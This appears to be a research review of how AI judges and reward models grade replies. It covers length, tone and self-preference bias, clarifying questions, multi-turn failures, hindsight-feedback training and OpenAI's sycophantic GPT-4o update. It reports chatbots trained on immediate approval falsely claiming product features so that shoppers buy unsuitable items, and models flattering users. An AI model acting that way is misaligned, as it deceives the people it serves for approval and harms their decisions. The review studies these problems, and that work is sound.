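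Newer judges are less likely to reward padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges from 2024 and 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, rewarded padding. All five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it and sometimes rejected the better answer because it was padded. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias (at most 0.010) in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for comparing chat assistants. The researchers warn against generalising from this result, since they used only one set of grading instructions and one measure of length bias.

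Longer answers still do well when they contain more substance. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight and a score 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. These answers differed naturally in length, whereas Soumik and Lukassen and colleagues compared an answer with a padded version of itself. The most likely explanation is that current judges discount filler but reward coverage, which puts a clarifying question at a disadvantage because it doesn't yet provide any of the answer.

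### Tone, citations and confidence

Lukassen and colleagues also rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and added invented citations to others. The newer judges were no more resistant to either change than the older ones. Across the padding and tone tests combined, the accuracy of the five 2026 judges fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Tone may not account for the whole effect, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear.

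Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. An emotional rewrite of the better answer lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Invented citations tended to make these judges less likely to choose an answer, whereas some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators found invented statistics convincing. On about a fifth of prompts, a typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 in response to citations, emotional tone, a change in the order of the answers or a claim about what most people prefer. A developer who counts only verdicts would miss this shift, but an assistant trained with the probability as its reward would still learn from it.

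There is much less evidence on whether judges mark down an honest "I'm not sure". Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hosking and colleagues showing that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. That work concerns false confidence, and a correct answer with a fair warning might fare differently. Neither Soumik nor Lukassen and colleagues compared the same answer with and without an expression of doubt. The fearful rewrites come closest, but making an answer fearful changes much more than its stated level of certainty. Judges plausibly mark down doubt, especially if they are instructed to treat caveats as clutter, but these audits don't establish it.

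### Whether judges notice a missing question

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested whether AI judges can recognise when an assistant should have asked a clarifying question. They generated pairs of conversations about scientific and financial documents, and made one conversation in each pair worse by planting a single flaw in one turn. In one of the seven types of flaw, the assistant confidently answers one reading of an ambiguous question. In another, called evasion, it hedges or avoids answering directly. The flawed turn had to match the others in length and tone so that judges couldn't use either to identify it. Each of 21 judges had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

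Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judge, reported every type of flaw about as often as it occurred. The weakest judges reported missing clarification about 15 percentage points too rarely. Each of the seven types made up about a seventh of the flaws, so these judges must have almost never reported missing clarification. They called most flaws evasion, overstating its share by as much as 42 points. Weak judges may therefore mistake a confident guess for hedging, even though the two are nearly opposites.

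This shows that good judges can notice a missing question when they have a list of possible flaws that includes it and can read the whole conversation. Conventional reward models have no such list.

A second experiment by Ansari and colleagues suggests how much the later turns matter. The eight models each played a doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and AI judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first when the judges had seen only its opening message and the patient's reply, but last after all eight turns. These rankings are the judges' opinions and don't measure whether a patient would have got the right diagnosis.

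### A preference for familiar answers

AI judges also favour answers written by the same model. Ansari and colleagues measured this by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. This comparison cancels out the answer's quality, because every judge ranks a high-quality answer well.

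The judges did not know who had written what. When the researchers added the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. It stayed about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked without grading criteria. The judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Tang and colleagues found a similar effect. GPT-5.5 ranked second among their judges on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus ranked eleventh on GPT-5.5's conversations and third on its own.

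The other judges in these comparisons were also AI models, which may share blind spots. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met those standards. On tasks like these, a judge that favours its own model's answers could choose them over better human work.

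If a developer trains an assistant with a judge from the same model family, this preference may reinforce habits the assistant already has. A full plan for the Portugal request will be familiar to a judge that would have written one too.

### When length and coverage are good signs

Judges have good reasons to use these cues. If someone asks for a week-long itinerary for Portugal, a plan that stops partway through the week is worse than a complete one. Soumik included 25 pairs in which one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did so without also favouring padded answers, so they could distinguish missing content from missing filler.

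The doctors' questions are harder to interpret because an extra paragraph about doses or side effects may be what a doctor needs. Ansari and colleagues have not finished the physician review that could show how much of the reward for length was deserved. But they cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions, so at least some judges reward length when it can't help the reader.

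### What controls achieve

Telling a judge to ignore a cue does not reliably work. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard the length and order of the answers, but the 2026 judges still penalised padding, and all eight typed decision models still changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Tang and colleagues tried four rewritten prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, and none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6.

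Structural changes do better, such as having the judge compare the two answers in both orders and averaging the results, which cancels any preference for the answer shown first or second. Soumik combined this with step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear gain. Because the test measured agreement with people, it can't reveal a weakness that people and AI judges share. Completeness was also one of the five criteria, so a clarifying question would start at a disadvantage.

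In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for length in the AlpacaEval benchmark. It estimates how much of a judge's preference comes from the difference in length and removes that part. The method compares models over many replies, but the Portugal example shows how the same idea would affect a single pair.

Seven in ten judges picked the plan, which put its score 0.85 points ahead. Suppose the plan has 640 words and the question has 20, a difference of five doublings. If earlier comparisons suggest that each doubling adds 0.1 points regardless of quality, correcting for length takes 0.5 points off the plan's lead, leaving the plan with a 59% chance of winning. If each doubling adds 0.2 points, the correction is a full point, and the question has a 54% chance of winning.

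A length control can reverse the verdict in favour of a short question, but it helps every 20-word reply equally. A 20-word question about the user's favourite colour would gain as much as one about who can drive. The correction also stays the same when the request is clear. In the worked example with two possible readings, answering at once was better when one reading was 95% probable, but the correction would still push the assistant towards asking. Estimates of the effect of length also come mostly from comparing one full answer with another. Soumik's padded answers were 2.8 times as long as the originals, and the same rate may not hold when one reply is 32 times as long as the other.

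Removing the formatting helps even less. It takes away an unfair advantage with a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the plan still has seven days of content that the question lacks. A judge with no bias about length or layout could still treat the question as a reply with the useful part missing, like one of Soumik's cut-off answers.

Grading instructions can address this by specifying when a question is the right reply. Tang and colleagues define good behaviour as asking when a request is truly ambiguous and answering directly when it is not, so a judge who follows their definition has no reason to reward questions for being short. The judge still has to decide which requests are ambiguous enough to justify a question, and a fluent, detailed plan can make the interpretation it is based on look like the only one.

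## Answering unclear requests at once or asking first

When a request has more than one plausible meaning, AI assistants usually pick one and answer it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that judges have encouraged this behaviour because those who see only the conversation so far may favour "complete but presumptuous answers" over questions that leave the task unfinished. Instead of testing this explanation, they tested a remedy in which the judge sees the next exchange before giving a verdict.

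### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues call their verdicts double-turn preferences. If the assistant's reply is a direct answer, the judge checks whether it is the answer they wanted. If the reply is a question, the judge answers it as the user would, then checks the assistant's next reply instead. Several judges do this for each request, because they may interpret it differently, and the preference label goes to the reply that satisfies the most judges.

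In the paper's example, both GPT-4 and Gemini answered a question about football by assuming which sport the user meant. Suppose three users ask the question, one meaning American football, one soccer and one Australian rules. A direct answer about American football satisfies one of them. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy all three, if the assistant then knows the answers. Asking whether they mean the men's or the women's game might leave the assistant still guessing at the sport and satisfying only one user. That would tie with the direct answer, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer so that the assistant doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. This penalizes questions only very lightly, because a question wins if it helps even one more user, however much it inconveniences the others.

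The method could use human judges, but the researchers simulated them. They started from real Google search queries for which annotators had recorded one or more correct answers. Each distinct answer became one simulated user, and a language model answered the assistant's questions as that user. A rare interpretation of a query therefore counted as much as a common one, which favours asking questions more than a realistic mix of users would.

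The researchers first trained three small open models to ask clarifying questions, using examples written by GPT-4. Each model then wrote six possible questions for each query, and the researchers ranked these and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. One version used rankings from Starling, a reward model trained on over 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, and another used double-turn labels. The test used 1,960 queries, with GPT-4 playing the users and a separately trained model giving the final answers. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a system's answers are correct and cover more of the answers that different users expected.

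| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Learns to ask from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, then a single-turn reward model ranks its questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Same, then double-turn labels rank its questions | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

For Llama 3, training on the single-turn reward model's rankings made the questions slightly less useful, while double-turn labels added five points. The single-turn rankings helped the other two models, but double-turn labels helped them more.

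Some of the benefit of asking may come from the test's design. On the 788 queries with only one correct answer, Llama 3 scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 with double-turn training, although there were no competing answers to choose between. The simulated user had access to the correct answer when it replied to the assistant's question. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give strong hints. A real user who doesn't know the answer could not give such hints.

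### Whether judges really prefer answers

The comparison between 30.9 and 36.5 is only among clarifying questions. It shows that a single-turn reward model is poor at choosing which question to ask. The hypothesis is about how often a judge prefers answering immediately over asking a clarifying question, which this comparison doesn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues also trained another set of models on pairs that set questions against direct answers. But they ranked those pairs only with double-turn labels, so the experiment has no single-turn judge for comparison. The Llama 3 model from this set asked on 57% of queries and scored 29.1, well below the model that always asked. The Llama 2 version agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected from asking at random equally often. It was better at recognising unambiguous queries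 that it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%), so the labels seem to have trained it to detect these more than to detect ambiguity.

The evidence that assistants seldom ask is clearer. In tests with people's own health questions, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, found that the first reply from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contained no question in 90.1% of conversations and a specific clarifying question in 8.0%. This could be because judges had marked questions down, but it could also be because the example conversations that developers use early in training contain few questions, or because most of the users' messages were clear enough to answer directly.

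A developer could test whether judges prefer immediate answers because they cannot see the next exchange. Judges would choose between an answer and a sensible question, first without the next exchange and then with it. If they switched to the question only when they could see the next exchange, its absence would be the cause of their earlier preference. If they still preferred the answer, they might dislike being asked questions.

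### When the details arrive one at a time

An early guess does little harm if the assistant can drop it once the user supplies more information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether assistants can do this by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces. The requests came from existing tests and covered Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, school maths problems, table captions and document summaries.

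In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will need to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting come up in later messages. For most tasks, a small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

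Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, performance was 39% lower when the details arrived over several turns than when the user gave the original request in one message. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so rewording was not the main reason for the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the request into two pieces was enough to lower performance.

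Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each request ten times, and the models' best runs were only about 16% worse than with complete requests. But the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The same assistant might therefore give a user with an unclear request an excellent result or a useless one.

Early answers seem to be part of the cause. In the programming and maths tasks, models varied in how long they waited before attempting a full answer:

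| First full answer comes in | Average final score |
|---|---|
| The first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| The second fifth | 40.5 |
| The third fifth | 51.7 |
| The fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| The last fifth | 64.4 |

This is only a correlation, and the problems on which models answered early may have been harder in other ways. The stopping rule could also exaggerate the pattern, because a correct answer ended the conversation. If the researchers measured timing against each conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt would fall into the last group. In the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer on the first turn, so early and late attempts could not be compared.

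Another of their experiments gives better evidence that earlier turns lower performance. After a split conversation, the user repeated all the details in one final message, and the assistant tried again. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining difference must come from what was already in the conversation, including its own wrong answers. Even correct programs showed traces of earlier attempts, and were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from a complete request.

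This makes guessing riskier than in the worked example with two readings, which assumed that a second attempt is as good as a first. In that example, answering at once was slightly better than asking (0.82 against 0.80) if every user whose request was misread came back. If the second attempt succeeds only 60% of the time instead of 90%, the value of answering at once falls to 0.70.

### Newer models and medical cases

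In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated four of these tasks with newer models. They put the pieces of each request in a logical order, because a random order can make a simple request hard to understand. GPT-5.2's score still fell from above 90% with complete requests to 48.5% with split ones. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The leading companies released newer models in autumn 2026, so the drop may be different now.

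Strong models recover much better in medical diagnosis. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 written cases into pieces such as the patient's history, symptoms and laboratory results. Eleven models saw the multiple-choice question first and could change their answer at any later turn. They were told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns.

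On the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time. Its final answer was right 94.8% of the time, almost the same as when it saw the whole case at once (95.5%). It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Weaker models did not recover as well. Med42-70B, a model specialised for medicine, almost always answered before it had seen any of the case. Its first answer was right 38.5% of the time and its final answer 68.3%, compared with 86.3% when it saw the whole case at once.

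Fang and colleagues also found that laboratory results prompted GPT-5-mini to commit to an answer. When the results appeared in the second of ten turns, the model gave its first answer immediately in 75% of cases. Moving the same results to a later turn delayed its answers. A model could similarly answer at once when a user's first message includes one striking detail but leaves out several ordinary ones.

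Recovery was probably better in medicine partly because an assistant choosing from a list can switch to another option, while a programming assistant has to find and remove every line that depended on its mistake. The design also helped, because the assistant received the rest of the case regardless of what it had said. A patient who receives a confident diagnosis after two messages may stop there, and 76.5% is the relevant figure for that patient.

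Training can also reduce premature answering. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to wait or ask while details were missing, then answer as they would have if given everything in one message. On maths problems split across messages, the models reached 92% to 100% of the performance they originally had when the same details came in a single message. They could already solve the problems but needed to learn when to answer. After only the first stage of training, they put off answering too often.

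### Unclear requests in real conversations

Language models played the users in most of these tests, and few people would reveal a maths problem in five separate messages. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied real use, analysing 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude answer their questions about each conversation and received only the combined results.

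Most people gave Claude broad, loosely worded goals. Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, an unclear request led Claude to misinterpret what the user wanted. In another 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the unclear request alone caused the friction, and most of the rest involved the model's own errors or limitations.

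People took active steps to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, and in about half they corrected Claude directly or supplied what was missing. These direct repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. This suggests that users whose requests are misread can be fairly likely to come back, which strengthens the case for answering at once. But these figures cover only conversations in which Claude could detect a problem, and someone who copies a plausible wrong answer and leaves may show no sign of one.

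Users also put more effort into important tasks. When the stakes were high, their requests were about 21% more specific on the researchers' scale than when the task was trivial, and the conversations were almost twice as long (12.4 turns instead of 6.5). So an assistant may get clearer instructions when a mistake would be serious, but its first reply can also affect more later turns.

Shao and colleagues count friction as productive if it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. That could include both someone who sees a draft logo and realises what they wanted, and someone who has to explain twice which of two spreadsheets they meant. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes friction in its summary of the study as "a sort of creative tension", which fits the first case better than the second. Users asked the clarifying questions that the study reports,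 so we can't tell from it whether a question from Claude would have prevented the misunderstanding.

The percentages are also rough. The researchers checked each set of labels by hand on ten public conversations. Claude's labels initially matched theirs 56% of the time, and they revised the instructions until all the labels matched on those same ten. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some of the outside researchers' questions worked on public conversations but produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude. Such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations.

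### The case for answering for the typical user

Liu and colleagues argue that when information is missing, it makes sense for an assistant to work out what a typical user would mean and offer a provisional answer, because people generally expect some immediate help and don't want to be asked repeatedly for clarification. For example, a user who sees a seven-day plan for Portugal can say "slower, please, and no driving", which may be easier than answering a list of questions about pace and transport.

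They call this a rational strategy because developers train assistants to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. Zhang and colleagues suspect the same influence, but neither team measured it. As in the rule for when to ask, whether the strategy also helps the user depends on how common the typical reading is and how much harm a wrong guess does.

Liu and colleagues also object that the simulated users in Laban and Hayashi's test were unusually passive. When the assistant made a wrong assumption, these users supplied the next detail without objecting, so the assistant could take their silence as agreement. Laban and Hayashi, however, think their test was too easy, because their users always ended up giving all the necessary information. The Claude conversations support Liu and colleagues on corrections. About half of the conversations with friction included a direct repair, such as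 "no, I meant the other file", which gives the assistant a much better chance of dropping its first guess.

Their solution keeps the assistant's immediate answers but adds a second model, called a mediator, between it and the user. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following a few rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful requests. This raised GPT-5.2's average on split requests from 48.5% to 72.6% without further training. Giving the assistant a searchable memory of what the user had said helped far less. GPT-4o-mini improved from 53.6% to 56.5% with the memory and to 73.9% with the mediator.

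A large part of the loss therefore comes from how assistants combine details they already have, and an extra question would not necessarily fix that. The same result weakens a broader claim by Liu and colleagues that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The user's first message does lack it, but by the last turn of these tests the user had supplied everything, and Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap on maths problems through training alone.

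### What people wanted when they asked about their health

Sayres and colleagues at Google ran four studies in which people discussed their own health questions with an AI assistant. In the first, ten people who wanted to understand their symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and also asked questions. The other asked questions for several turns before giving any answer, and eight of the ten preferred it. One participant compared it to talking to a doctor and said it inspired more confidence because it asked for more information first.

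In the second study, eleven people with a wider range of questions used standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for relevant details as well as answer. This time, only one of ten directly answered the assistant's questions. Others changed the subject or asked for more detail on something in the answer. They said they had not always noticed the questions or thought them essential, and one person took them to be rhetorical. The answers were long, and the questions sometimes appeared in the middle. Yet when the researchers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

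Judges who reward a full, immediate answer are therefore responding to something many users want. But the same study shows that such a judge could miss whether the user noticed a sensible question at the end of a long answer, which only the user's next message reveals. A judge who scores each turn separately might give the response credit for both the answer and the question, since it seems to combine the advantages of answering at once and asking first.

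Google's team then changed the layout so that questions appeared in the main conversation and the current best answer in a separate column. In the final study, 130 people used this version and standard Gemini in random order. They found the version that asked questions more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goal, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose next time. Because the researchers had changed both the model and the layout, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the questions. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and the studies did not check whether people understood their health more accurately afterward.

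People asking what was causing their symptoms had longer conversations with the version that asked questions (5.0 turns on average, against 3.3 with standard Gemini), but conversation length did not differ significantly for other health questions. In the second study, people who preferred standard Gemini generally felt their questions depended less on personal details, and they tended to finish within one or two turns. Someone who wants to know what a vaccine protects against may need only an immediate answer.

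These participants had real questions of their own and judged each assistant after a whole conversation, whereas an annotator usually has neither advantage. The eight people who preferred to wait for an answer had seen what the assistant did with the information they gave it. They might have been less enthusiastic if they had been asked to grade it on its first question alone.

### When the assistant asks and still gets it wrong

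A clarifying question helps only if the assistant can use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) measured this with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations about financial data. Some of the users' questions were ambiguous, for example because they left out the year or product. At first, both models almost always answered these questions directly. After training on example conversations, Llama asked for clarification on 68% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen on 71%, and both still answered clear questions directly almost every time.

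Their final answers were much weaker. When the models correctly chose to ask, Llama went on to give the right answer only 28% of the time and Qwen 18%. Across all ambiguous turns, including those where they should have asked but didn't, the figures were 19% and 13%.

Some of these failures occurred because the assistant asked about the wrong detail. The simulated user then replied only that the question was irrelevant, whereas a real person might have said what they meant anyway. Su and Healey's figures don't separate these cases from those where the assistant received the right information and then made a mistake. Both models are also small and several generations old, and finding the right number in a financial table is hard for them. Larger models may do much better, but the results show that deciding to ask and using the reply well are separate skills.

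A judge that rewards any sensible-looking question would give these two models high grades on about 70% of ambiguous turns, even though most of their users would still receive wrong answers. Double-turn labels avoid this by crediting a question only when the same assistant then answers correctly.

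## Advice that pleases at first and is regretted later

Grading one turn at a time would be safe if judges could accurately forecast where each reply leads, but they base their forecasts partly on the reply itself. Suppose the Portugal plan says that the train from Lisbon to Porto takes an hour and a half, when it takes about three. The week looks more relaxed, and a judge who doesn't check the timetable expects the user to enjoy it more. The false claim gets a higher grade because it raises the judge's expectations, and training makes such claims more likely.

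Knowing more about the user doesn't solve this. Travellers who grade their own plans know they have toddlers and no driving licence, but they haven't been on the trip yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose using hindsight ratings, which judges give after seeing what happened or a simulation of what would probably happen.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a user finishes a conversation and then acts on it, for example by buying something. The user's utility, U, is how well this turns out for them. It depends on the real situation, s, such as whether the product has a feature they need. It also depends on z, the user's state of mind after the conversation, because that determines what they do next. In slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define two values:

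foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, z)

The symbol Σ means a sum over every possible situation. In the foresight value, b(s | z) is how probable each situation seems to the user after reading the assistant's replies. In the hindsight value, w(s) is how probable each situation is according to a world model, a separate simulation of the facts and consequences.

A reply can raise both the foresight value and the hindsight value by leading the user to a better decision, which is what developers want. But it can also raise the foresight value just by making a good situation seem more likely. This doesn't raise the hindsight value, because w(s) doesn't depend on the reply.

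For example, suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and one cheap model's listing doesn't give the resolution. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant says that the resolution is unknown, the shopper leaves without buying, which is worth 0. If it falsely says that the listing confirms 8K, the shopper is 95% sure and buys the television. The value of the false claim then depends on where the probability comes from:

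| Source of the probability | Chance that the television has 8K | Value of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper's belief (foresight) | 95% | 0.90 |
| An accurate simulation | 20% | −0.60 |
| A somewhat inaccurate simulation | 35% | −0.30 |
| A very inaccurate simulation | 60% | 0.20 |
| A simulation that copies the assistant's claim | 95% | 0.90 |

An imperfect simulation can therefore still favour the honest reply. Even the very inaccurate one gives the assistant no reason to exaggerate further, because a bolder claim can't move the simulation's estimate above 60%. But that simulation would still reward the assistant for selling the television, so accuracy matters too. The simulation also has to be independent of the reply, as the last row shows. A language model that reads the conversation before simulating the outcome may accept the false claim as a fact, so Liang and colleagues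 suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

The simulation also has to cover enough time. A buyer can check a television's resolution on the first evening, but it may take years to find out whether a career change was a good idea. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees N steps of consequences, later steps can change the comparison between two replies by at most γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ), where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible difference over all time is 10. Later steps can then change the comparison by at most 3.1 if the judge sees 10 steps, and by at most 0.05 if the judge sees 50.

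### A shop where only the chatbot knows the products

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated online shop. The customer chooses between three products, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a laptop's battery life. A feature can be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of this, while the customer has to ask about the features and sometimes about the price. Each customer has an essential requirement, and some also want the lowest price. Their utility is:

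- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid

In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, the cheaper of the two televisions known to have 8K.

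The chatbots were small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. Each simulated customer visited two shops, decided what to buy in each, and judged which shop's service was more satisfactory. In ordinary RLHF the customer made this judgment immediately, and in the hindsight version it first received some information about the outcome. Training used 10,000 such comparisons.

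With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, customers of the Llama 2 chatbot ended up with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. The worst possible purchase scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something unsuitable. On average, they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama 2 itself, rather than the larger and more accurate model, simulated the outcomes.

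Better instructions would not have helped the customers much. The lowest mark on the rating scale was already reserved for a chatbot that gave "misleading or incorrect information", but customers who couldn't see the features couldn't apply that rule.

The same pattern appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate feedback in the shop also made Llama 3 slightly worse at recognising made-up answers. Its accuracy on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests this ability, fell from 57% to 50%. With hindsight training instead, it was 58%.

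Hindsight corrects only the errors that the outcome reveals. Another customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a hindsight-trained chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. A customer who finds that the racks adjust has no reason to complain unless they also learn about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues call this limited information partial hindsight. When they gave the simulated customers full information about the products, satisfaction and utility matched more closely.

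### Ratings before and after people learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each of them to one of two versions of Llama 3, trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each person received a shopping task with a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which is how the study measured regret. (This is the everyday sense of the word, not the technical one that Knox and colleagues use.)

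| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are so close that chance could easily explain the difference. A developer who collected only these ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although its customers did far better. First ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant relationship with how well customers' purchases turned out, while higher first ratings of the second chatbot tended to go with better purchases.

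This harm was measured, but in a simple and artificial setting. The participants had invented requirements and weren't spending their own money. They chose questions from a short menu and received replies that the chatbots had written in advance, so they couldn't press a chatbot that sounded too confident. The models were small and date from 2023 and 2024. The training feedback came from a language model, although Liang and colleagues checked ten scenarios with 30 people each and found that the model's choice of shop always matched the majority's. That is reassuring for simple purchases, but we can't infer much from it about more personal decisions.

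A shop could also solve the problem more simply by giving the judge the product catalogue, so that it can mark down false claims immediately. Hindsight is more useful for questions that no catalogue can answer, such as whether to confront a friend. But those outcomes are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with complicated, long-term consequences may need a more elaborate method.

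### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

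OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second explanation, says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to the use of memory and newer data. Another added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

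Those ratings came from users with real questions, who knew things that hired annotators don't. But most users probably rate a reply soon after reading it, when they can judge how it makes them feel but not how the advice will turn out.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so this one relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. It was therefore unlikely to reveal that the approval was misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later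 described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release
- change its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction

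Neither explanation describes how the company would measure long-term satisfaction, which is the hardest of these changes.

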